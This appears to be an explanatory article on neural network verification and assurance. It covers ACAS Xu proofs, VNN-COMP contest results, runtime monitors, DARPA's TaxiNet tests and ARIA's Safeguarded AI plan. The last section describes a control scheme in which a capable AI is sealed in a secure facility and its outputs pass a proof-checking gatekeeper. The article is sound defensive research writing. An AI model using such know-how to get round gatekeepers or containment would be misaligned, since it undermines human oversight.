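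The standard test for such tools is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and the five outputs score the possible pieces of advice. The Stanford group that wrote Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, defined ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The field's 2025 annual contest allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

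Vanderbilt's *NNV* takes the whole set of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, which outputs the network can reach. It represents each set as a star set, which is a starting point plus some directions of movement, with limits on how far one can move in each direction. This keeps track of how the quantities depend on each other. In the small example, NNV could write *x* as 0.5 + 1.5*a*, where *a* lies between −1 and 1. When both units are on, the first gives 0.5 + 1.5*a* and the second gives 1.5*a* − 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *a* and leaves exactly 1, whereas interval bounds had lost the connection between the two units. In exact mode, NNV splits a star set in two whenever a ReLU could be either on or off, so the number of sets can still double with each unit. It can instead use a single, slightly larger set, which is faster but may be too loose to prove the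 property.

The version Vanderbilt enters in the contest combines these options. It first tests a fixed number of random inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only if necessary. For larger networks, it can fall back on a statistical method that gives a probability instead of a proof.

*Verisig* deals with a network that controls a machine. A single correct output proves little in this setting, because each action changes the machine's situation and therefore the network's next input. Suppose a taxiing aircraft starts up to a metre to either side of the centre line, and its controller halves the error at each step. After one step the aircraft is within 0.5 metres of the line. A method that ignores how the correction depends on the error would add the largest possible correction, 0.5 metres, to the largest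 possible error, 1 metre, and give a bound of 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the true error is at most a millimetre, but this method's bound is about 58 metres.

Verisig avoids this by turning the network into the same kind of mathematics that engineers already use for the vehicle. It was designed for networks with smooth units called sigmoids, σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), in place of ReLUs. If *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*), then *g* starts at ½ when *t* = 0 and obeys the differential equation

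d*g*/d*t* = *z* · *g* · (1 − *g*)

When *t* reaches 1, *g* equals σ(*z*), the unit's output. Evaluating the network then means solving a set of differential equations over a fixed time, so existing programs for analysing moving machines can analyse the network and the vehicle together. One of the first test cases was a simulated car whose engine was too weak to drive straight up a hill. Its controller had only a few dozen units, and the property to be proved was that the car would reach the top from any starting position within a given range.

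### How large a network can anyone verify?

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP contest, which grew out of a 2019 workshop, according to VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the violating input.

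Eight teams took part in the contest in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) reported in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, which the organisers ran on 3,618 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the sizes of most of the networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A selection shows that the size of a network is closely tied to the strength of the property.

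| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What each property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | A band of states around the point where the drone is stable |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within fixed limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one photograph |
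| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one photograph |
| VGG16, a classifier for large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one photograph |

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as ACAS Xu, but the properties at the bottom of the table are much weaker. A successful proof of a safety certificate covers every situation the controller could encounter within its limits, while a proof for VGG16 covers only small changes to a single picture, sometimes to just one pixel. The contest had 18 such VGG16 problems in 2026 and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. Solving all 18 would have shown almost nothing about how VGG16 classifies other photographs.

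VGG16 was first used in the contest in 2022 and is still the largest network on the organisers' list. Since then, progress has mainly meant a wider variety of networks and more tools that can attempt the difficult ones. In 2025, VGG16 and the vision transformers were in the optional track because fewer than half of the participants had voted to include them in the main one. Both were in the main track in 2026.

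The leading tool in 2025 and 2026 was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, propagates those bounds through the network, and adjusts the lines' slopes to make the final bounds as tight as possible. With the best slopes, it can prove an upper limit of 1.33 for the two-unit example without any splitting, compared with 2 from interval bounds. If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the tool splits on a unit and recalculates. Graphics processors can do these calculations for thousands of cases at once. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on this approach.

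In the main track of the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties and found violations of another 1,082. NNV proved 747, found 354 violations, and came fifth of seven. It was fifth again in 2026, and Marabou did not enter in either year. The tools from the Assured Autonomy years helped to establish the field but no longer lead it. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced the 2026 runner-up, *vibecheck*, in two months using Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. AI systems may therefore greatly reduce the work of writing verification tools, although that does not make the proofs easier to find.

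Verification tools can themselves have bugs. Under the 2025 contest's strict scoring, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or reported a violation without supplying it. One of them, which is not claimed to produce real proofs, did this 55 times, and the other two did it seven times in total. To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of problems in which every property is false but the violation is hard to find, so any "proof" probably comes from a bug.

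Another difficulty is that many tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real chips round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. When they accepted violations that were off by up to a millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers across all the tools rose from 62 to 495, of which 437 came from the tool whose results are not claimed to be real proofs. In 2026 they fixed the exact software on which they checked each claimed violation, and acknowledged that this makes borderline results reproducible without settling which answer is right. They eventually want every tool to supply its proofs in a form that others can check.

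The largest AI systems are far beyond this scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2 is a transformer, and the vision transformers in the contest, which have a similar design, are about 13 million times smaller. The α,β-CROWN team had to limit them to two or three layers and replace one of their standard operations with another that is easier to verify. These transformers classify about 60% of photographs correctly in a ten-category test on which ordinary networks exceed 95%.

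The contest comes closest to language with two small classifiers that could act as filters for a chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. The classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, then makes its decision from those numbers. The proof covers only the classifier, so it doesn't protect the user if the language model represents an unusual wording of the question in an unexpected way.

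### The missing specification for pictures

Even with faster tools, perception networks would still lack a specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem because its inputs are meaningful quantities such as distances and angles. An expert can express "the other aircraft is ahead and approaching" as a few conditions on them. Collins found another suitable case in aircraft maintenance, where networks with up to 262,000 parameters use sensor readings to predict how much longer a component will last. Engineers can state in advance what range the prediction should fall in for given readings, or how it should change as one reading rises.

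Since 2026, a new version of the contest's specification language has made requirements like these easier to state, by letting researchers write properties that compare two runs of one network, or two different networks. One such property is that an extra missed payment must never turn a loan refusal into an approval. But researchers can still only write such requirements for inputs that have a meaning of their own, such as missed payments, and not for single pixels.

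For pictures, researchers usually borrow a specification from a human label. They take one photograph, *x*₀, that someone has already labelled, and try to prove that

label(*x*) = label(*x*₀) whenever |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

Here ε is the largest change allowed. For the vision transformers it is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. This property, called local robustness, helps against an attacker who makes changes too small to notice. It concerns only pictures that are almost identical to one that a person has already labelled. A proof for every photograph in a test set would not cover a photograph of the same street taken an hour later, when the light has changed and the pedestrians have moved.

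Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. In one set of problems, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois, the picture changes because a robot's camera moves by around 0.01 millimetres or turns by around 0.00025 degrees. For the contest, the researchers give each pixel a lowest and highest value over the whole movement. The tool therefore has to check every combination of those values, including many pictures that no camera could take.

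A more ambitious approach is to train a second network to generate the images. The contest includes a controller for a taxiing aircraft that normally steers by camera. Its designers attached it to a network that had learned to generate the camera view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its angle, and two numbers for everything else that varies in the scene. Together, the two form a single network with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters. An engineer can then state a property in terms of distance and angle, such as a limit on how the aircraft should steer when it is two metres to the left, without defining the centre line in pixels.

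The generator replaces the missing specification, but it was trained on examples, and nobody has proved that it can produce every view the aircraft might meet. Only two numbers represent everything from the weather to other vehicles. If the camera shows snow on the taxiway and the generator never learned to produce snow, the engineer has no guarantee, and the aircraft needs some other way to detect that it has left the conditions covered by the proof.

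## Monitors, demonstrations and what DARPA funded next, 2018 to 2026

Assured Autonomy would keep checking an aircraft in service in case it met something unexpected, such as snow. Software called a runtime monitor would watch the system as it operated and signal when the guarantees might no longer hold. A simple backup would then take over, and engineers would use the monitor's readings to update the assurance case.

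### Putting limits around a network that nobody can certify

The civil aviation rules for software, DO-178C, require evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers normally show that it does nothing else by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that their tests have exercised all the code. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explained that this fails for a neural network because nothing in its source code corresponds to a requirement. His team at Collins Aerospace left the network unchanged and surrounded it with software they could verify.

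In the team's design for a taxiing aircraft, the network steers using a camera while three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line by conventional methods. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, another finds the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. The third is used only when the other two are unavailable. A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager uses it to choose between normal speed, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code was correct.

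The team tested the design by deliberately using badly trained networks. At four in the afternoon they ran a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened in both cases. Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no success rate.

The main doubt about the approach is whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS gives the aircraft's position without using the camera image, and stopping is usually safe. A car that has to recognise a pedestrian has no such independent source, and an aircraft in the air can't stop. Like the HACMS geofence, the design works whatever goes wrong inside the network. But it needs a safe limit that someone can state and measure.

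### A monitor for unfamiliar pictures

Without an independent estimate, a monitor can still measure how much the current input differs from the training data. One method, conformal prediction, compares each new input with ordinary examples held out from training.

Suppose engineers keep back 99 ordinary pictures, called the calibration set, and a program scores how unusual each one is. A new picture arrives, and only 1 of the 99 has a score at least as high. The new picture's conformal *p*-value is

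*p* = (1 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 2/100

The extra 1 on each side counts the new picture itself. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, so it has a 2% chance of ranking in the top two. An engineer who raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.02 or less will therefore get false alarms on at most 2% of ordinary pictures. This holds for any scoring program and any network, so the method appeals to people who can't analyse either.

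The guarantee only limits false alarms to 2% on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky choice of 99 pictures can produce more. It does not limit missed alarms. A useless program that gave every picture a random score would still keep false alarms to 2%, but would catch only 2% of the strange pictures. A *p*-value of 0.02 also does not mean that there is a 98% chance that the picture is strange, or that the network is wrong about it.

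Video causes a further problem, because the calculation treats the new picture as a fresh draw from the same source, while consecutive frames are nearly identical. An ordinary but rare sight can therefore set off the alarm in frame after frame. Even without that, a false alarm rate of 2% is too high, because a camera taking 20 frames a second would produce a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average.

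Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, work that DARPA partly funded at Vanderbilt University, dealt with this by combining several *p*-values. (Their formula leaves out the two extra 1s and would give 1/99 here, a difference that hardly matters with the 2,040 calibration images they used.) The combined score is

*M* = ∫₀¹ Π ε *p*ᵢ^(ε − 1) dε

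where the product runs over the recent *p*-values. The effect is easiest to see with ε fixed at ½, when each *p*-value contributes a factor of 0.5 ÷ √*p*. Ten *p*-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.03, while ten of 0.02 multiply to about 305,000. One odd frame therefore changes the score only modestly, but a run of them makes it explode.

Cai and Koutsoukos tried two ways of getting enough *p*-values. In one, a second network generates several variations of the current picture. The other uses the most recent frames, which they acknowledge are correlated, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. In one ordinary run, a speed-limit sign that the second network could not reproduce well lowered the *p*-values until the car had passed it.

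In the main test, a simulated car had to brake for a stationary one, using a network to estimate the distance from camera images. The network had been trained on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. In one run with heavier rain, its error grew to almost 11 metres and the car crashed. Over 200 runs, the monitors raised the alarm in all 92 that went beyond the training range and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average delay before an alarm was between 0.6 and about 1 second, and a car at the test speeds covers roughly 25 metres in a second. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each run at the alarm, so they did not test whether a backup could still have braked in time.

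They also tested a self-driving controller against black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Unusual inputs are not always dangerous, and a vehicle that stops for every one may stop too often to be useful.

### An assurance case with a number in it

An alarm still has to change what the vehicle does and, eventually, what its makers claim about it. In the DARPA-funded paper *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) tried to connect the behaviour of the same taxiing aircraft to the claims made about it. They took one claim from its assurance case, that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centre line, and calculated at each moment the probability that the claim was true.

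Their model divides the width of the runway into nine strips and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It updates these probabilities using the current picture, the steering network's earlier estimates, and a flag that shows whether the picture looks abnormal. It also predicts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the two-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The system then uses the result to order the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue. Asaadi and colleagues chose the 30% threshold with their industrial partners, as a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and the risk of stopping too often.

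The steering network had over two million parameters, about ten times as many as the taxiing controller in the verification contest. The table compares the network's position estimates with the model's judgement in simulated conditions that were new to both.

| Network's training | Test conditions | Safe positions recognised (network / model) | Violations recognised (network / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
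| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 7.30 am | 85% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10.15 am | 83% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7.30 am | 87% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11.45 am | 100% / 98% | 20% / 80% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12.15 pm | 100% / 80% | 1% / 99% |

In the last row, the network missed 99% of the times the aircraft was too far from the line. The model caught nearly all of them, but it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe positions. This is a good result, but the model also relies on machine learning, using 280 decision trees trained on simulator images labelled with the aircraft's true position. The monitor therefore needs assurance too, and Asaadi and colleagues left the reliability of its software to later work.

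Another Vanderbilt team turned a whole hazard analysis into a running estimate. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, started from bow-tie diagrams, which engineers use to show how a threat leads to an accident and which barriers stand in the way. The rate of accidents is the rate of the threat multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails:

*R*(accident) = *R*(threat) × *P*(barrier 1 fails) × *P*(barrier 2 fails) × …

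Suppose an obstacle appears once an hour, the network fails to brake for it 1% of the time, and a separate emergency brake fails 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives an estimated 0.001 collisions an hour, or one in 1,000 hours. If heavy rain raises the two failure rates to 30% and 50%, the estimate becomes 0.15 an hour, or one in less than seven hours, which would justify slowing down. In Hartsell and colleagues' system, the failure rates change with the weather, known faults and the monitors' readings. Over 600 simulated drives, the estimates correlated strongly with actual collisions, and each took 0.3 milliseconds to calculate, not counting the time the monitors took. The multiplication assumes that, in any given conditions, the network and the emergency brake fail independently. If mud covers both the camera and the radar, the real risk could be much higher than the estimate.

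Both systems update a safety estimate while the vehicle is moving, but neither rewrites the argument for its safety, and methods for doing so have developed much more slowly. Asaadi and colleagues thought people should revise the argument between missions, but left the question of how for later. According to Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, engineers traditionally took the need to change an argument after a system entered service as a sign that the argument had been invalid from the start. The paper still listed updating the case as current work. A year later, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, proposed a framework for linking such updates to measurements of safety in service. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) divides assurance into design, operation and later evolution,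 but works out only the design stage in detail.

### What the taxiing network got wrong

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports the most informative published test of the taxiing aircraft. The team tested TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for the programme. They used VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit that looks for situations in which a whole vehicle breaks its specification, and ran all the tests in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

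Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In most tests, Fremont and colleagues let it start up to eight metres from the line and gave it ten seconds to get within the limit. It then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. They varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

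TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network rather than the steering controller.

Plotting the results against each condition showed that TaxiNet performed badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crossed and interrupted the markings. On clear afternoons, its performance rose and fell from hour to hour although the light was good. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

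This is a much stronger explanation than a saliency map, because the researchers removed the shadow and measured the difference. They could do this because they controlled the simulator and had a precise requirement for the whole aircraft.

They then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before, chosen in different ways.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
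|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New images from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New images from evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The retrained networks no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. The crossing was harder to fix. With a network trained with extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed by several metres, and this network did worse than the other retrained ones along the rest of the runway. When the researchers continued training the network that had passed 82% of its runs, adding more pictures of the crossing, its pass rate fell to 73%. A programmer can often correct one fault in conventional software without changing the rest of the program, but retraining adjusts the whole network.

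Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for deployment. Their method finds failures but does not prove that none remain.

### From the simulator to real vehicles

The programme ran some of its tools on hardware. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations at the end of the first phase. Boeing provided a simulation rig and a small test aircraft. Neema told Inside the Air Force that Boeing's equipment for the programme included a modified Cessna. During the live exercise, the monitors detected an obstacle on the ground and the aircraft steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

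On land, HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research centre on the Polaris MRZR, a light military off-road vehicle. The team first used its tools to find situations in which the AI might misbehave, and confirmed in simulation that they were unsafe. It then worked on the vehicle itself, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles. A learned component classified laser readings as ground or not ground, so that the vehicle could treat anything that was not ground as an obstacle. DARPA reports that this component satisfied "mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline system, but does not specify the properties or the size of the improvement.

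Northrop Grumman set the underwater problem, which was to inspect seafloor equipment without a map. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania supplied the learned components and the assurance tools. DARPA reported gains in performance, which show little about safety. It said the vehicle worked from basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, used much less time and energy, and did in one mission what would usually take several.

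Vanderbilt's more detailed underwater results came from simulation. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) used a model of the BlueROV2, a small commercial vehicle with six thrusters. A network compared the commands sent to the thrusters with their actual speeds to detect whether one was failing and estimate how badly. A conformal monitor then checked whether the diagnosis was reliable enough to use. If it was, the software redistributed the work among the thrusters so that the mission could continue. The team ran more than 400 simulations and left the move to the real vehicle for later research.

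DARPA's account of the hardware trials doesn't report the number of runs, the failure rate or progress against the targets that Neema had shown bidders. The trials show that the tools could run on real machines in real time, but not how often they would fail. HACMS offered better evidence on this because it had a red team. The nearest equivalent in Neema's programme was Boeing's decision to keep its training images secret from Berkeley, which applied only to a simulator.

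Neema said at the time that important work remained before the technology could be deployed. In the second phase, Collins worked on avoiding collisions in the air, and on deciding when to abandon a take-off or landing. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are positions, headings and speeds, which suit the proof tools better than camera images.

### What reached certification and products

The idea of certifying the software around a complex component predates Assured Autonomy, whose researchers started work in 2018. Collins followed ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 industry standard for keeping drones within safe flight limits when they contain functions too complex to verify. Cofer described the aim as developing the standard until the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would accept monitors built to it. A manufacturer could then change the learned part without recertifying the whole aircraft. Collins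 showed how a neural network could fit into this scheme, which is useful to regulators but falls well short of a certified aircraft.

The assurance-case work could reach users through AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for building such cases. Denney and Pai develop the tool, and Collins prepared its taxiing case for export to it. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) reports briefings to the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and requests for the tool from companies in aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity. Those requests are evidence of interest in assurance cases generally. The developers still wanted to add the ability to update a case during a mission.

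Most of what the programme left behind is research software. Berkeley published its extensions to VerifAI, and Vanderbilt's toolchain for designing and checking learned components is available as AbLECPS's *ALC Toolchain public release* (2023), with the simulated BlueROV2 as a worked example. Vanderbilt has also prepared the vehicle's software to run on the real hardware, according to Vanderbilt University's *BlueROV2 Autonomy*. In 2022, DOT&E reported an expectation that the programme's tools would become part of design products for commercial and military customers. None of these accounts names such a product, a certified vehicle or a military unit that depends on the tools. By contrast, saliency software from Explainable AI is documented as part of the Pentagon's testing tools.

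The concepts have spread more widely than the code. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites the 2020 article in which Asaadi, Denney and colleagues introduced their dynamic assurance cases, as well as a 2024 paper that applies a similar idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A citation is a modest form of influence, and these models are very different from aircraft. The taxiing team could measure whether an aircraft stayed within two metres of a painted line, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a general-purpose model is behaving safely.

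### ANSR, AIQ and CLARA

DARPA has since funded three programmes that address the same problems. The first, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Assured Autonomy had mostly left the network as it was and built checks around it. ANSR's aim suggests that DARPA no longer thought this was enough, and wanted people to be able to inspect part of the decision itself and prove things about it. When the input is a camera image, a symbolic layer in ANSR has to solve the same problem as the Dallas and UCLA models from Explainable AI, which relied on a neural network to recognise what was in the picture.

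Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. A test score measures how a system did on one set of questions, and a local robustness proof covers small changes to one image. Neither gives an engineer a sound way to predict performance on a new kind of task, and AIQ appears intended to provide one.

Through CLARA, DARPA is asking industry for high-assurance AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Its stated reason is close to the case it made for its first two programmes. An agency asking for bids will naturally describe its problem as unsolved, so the wording is weak evidence about how much the earlier work achieved. The choice of problem is stronger evidence, because DARPA could have paid to bring the existing monitors and proof tools into service but instead went back to how the systems are built.

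## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to November 2025: the plan for a gatekeeper

DARPA's later programmes returned to the way AI systems are built. ARIA instead planned to leave the most powerful models opaque and prove that their outputs were safe. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", directed the programme and set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio became the programme's scientific director.

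Dalrymple started from the two usual ways of checking a frontier model before release. In an evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Either method can show that a model is dangerous, but a clean result is weak evidence about prompts that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every plausible starting condition in the setting where the AI system would operate.

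ARIA hoped to demonstrate this by the end of 2027 in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Its examples included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and running clinical trials. The verified system had to be more reliable than existing operations and better at the job. This was a harder target than Gunning's for Explainable AI, which required only that more explainable models keep a high level of performance.

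Dalrymple also had a political aim, which was to make it rational for AI developers to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees of this kind. In his model, agreement becomes rational if the research would take less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems would earn more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. He put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would move them to 13 years and 6%. He assumed these numbers rather than measuring them.

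### From world model to gatekeeper

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to order one of its medicines. Under ARIA's plan, the work would go roughly like this:

1. *World model.* Pharmacists and modellers, helped by AI assistants, write an explicit mathematical model of the stock, including how fast the wards use it and how often deliveries are late. People have to audit this model, so it must be readable.
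2. *Specification.* The hospital states what must not happen and how much risk it accepts. It might require that the chance of running out is at most 1%.
3. *Controller.* A much more capable AI system trains a neural network to place the orders. ARIA considered a system this capable unsafe to use directly, so it would stay sealed inside a secure facility.
4. *Proof certificate.* The sealed system also searches for a proof that the network meets the specification within the world model, and writes the proof in a form that a small program can check.
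5. *Gatekeeper.* If the proof passes, the gatekeeper lets the network place orders. If it fails, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, and the sealed system tries again.
6. *Backup.* Monitoring software keeps comparing the real deliveries with the model. If they stop matching, or if the gatekeeper cannot verify a decision, a more cautious controller takes over. It performs less well, but its guarantees cover a wider range of situations.

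Nobody has to understand or trust the sealed system, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. Checking a proof is easy, like checking a completed sudoku, even though finding it may take enormous effort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the general approach, puts a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to verify by hand.

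The plan requires the world model to be transparent, rather than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues defend this with the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than any program that plays it well. A person can read the rules and check that every move is legal without knowing why the program chose it. They accept that it is an open question in each field whether a readable world model is easier to build than a readable controller. If the world model is easier, the hospital gets a guarantee about its medicine but no explanation of any particular order.

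The gatekeeper could work in two ways. It could require a single proof, before the network is switched on, that covers every situation in the model, but the number of cases may grow exponentially, as it does for the networks in the verification contest. Or it could check each decision just before the network acts. This involves far fewer cases but requires a very fast verifier and a safe alternative if the check fails. Dalrymple left both options open. He also suggested using the verifier during training, either to block unsafe actions before the network takes them or to add the counterexamples it finds to the training data.

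### How a certificate limits the risk

Many of the certificates on Dalrymple's list give each possible situation a danger score. Suppose the hospital's stock goes up by one crate on 92% of days and down by one on the other 8%. The hospital starts with two crates, and zero crates is the unsafe state. The sealed system proposes a score of 1 for zero crates, divided by ten for each extra crate, so one crate scores 0.1 and two crates score 0.01.

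| Crates in stock | Score today | Average score tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsafe) | 1 | Not needed |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0892 |
| 2 (start) | 0.01 | 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.001 = 0.00892 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.92 × 0.0001 = 0.000892 |

In every safe row, tomorrow's average is lower than today's score. The same holds for any larger stock, because each row is a tenth of the one above. The checker only has to confirm three conditions on the score *V*:

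- *V*(*s*) ≥ 0 in every state *s*
- *V*(*s*) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- the average of *V* after one step from *s* is at most *V*(*s*), for every safe state *s*

If they all hold, then

*P*(ever reaching an unsafe state) ≤ *V*(start) = 0.01

To see why, suppose the chance of ever running out were 2%. If the score stops changing once the stock reaches zero, it would end at 1 in 2% of possible futures and could not be below 0 in the rest, so its average would eventually have to reach about 0.02. But the average starts at 0.01 and never rises, so the chance of running out can be no more than 1%. The exact figure in this model is about 0.76%, which the checker never needs to calculate.

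Mathematicians call a score like this a supermartingale. It allows a powerful kind of proof, because three short conditions cover an unlimited number of days and stock levels. The 8% depends on what the network orders in each situation, so someone still has to prove that the network's orders keep the risk that low. This is the hard part in practice, because such a proof has the same size limits as other proofs about neural networks.

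The bound also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a strike at the supplier means that the stock falls on 20% of days, the average score after a day with two crates is 0.0208, which is higher than 0.01, so the third condition fails. The real chance of running out is now 6.25%. The checker would still accept the certificate, because it uses the model's figure of 8%. A less obvious error would be to leave out of the model the fact that the storeroom holds only five crates. When the storeroom was full, the stock could fall but not rise, and eventually a long enough run of bad days would empty it. The chance of ever running out would then be 100%, though it might take years. ARIA avoided this problem by asking only for guarantees over a limited period.

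Modellers can partly protect the proof by putting a range in the model instead of a single number. The score above works for any daily chance of a fall up to one in eleven, even if the chance changes from day to day in the least favourable way. ARIA meant to use such ranges to handle Knightian uncertainty, where people know what could happen but cannot put a probability on it.

Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a world model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, a perfect proof gives about 90% confidence over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

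### Where the £59 million was meant to go

ARIA split the programme into areas and invited proposals for each. Theory researchers would design a mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs, and software teams would turn it into a platform with interfaces for non-mathematicians. Machine-learning teams would build the AI systems, and applications teams would test everything on real problems. Another group would study who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk.

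The planned amounts come from ARIA's calls for proposals and from notices to applicants, including Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* and *ARIA*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, published in April 2025, gives the machine-learning budget.

| Area | Planned funding | Planned number of teams | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 awards | Innovate UK Business Connect |
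| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m | 3–6 | Innovate UK Business Connect |
| Social and political questions | £3.4m for a first phase | 2–6 | ARIA, Innovate UK Business Connect |
| Machine learning | £1m for drafting proposals, then £18m | Up to 5, then 1 | ARIA |
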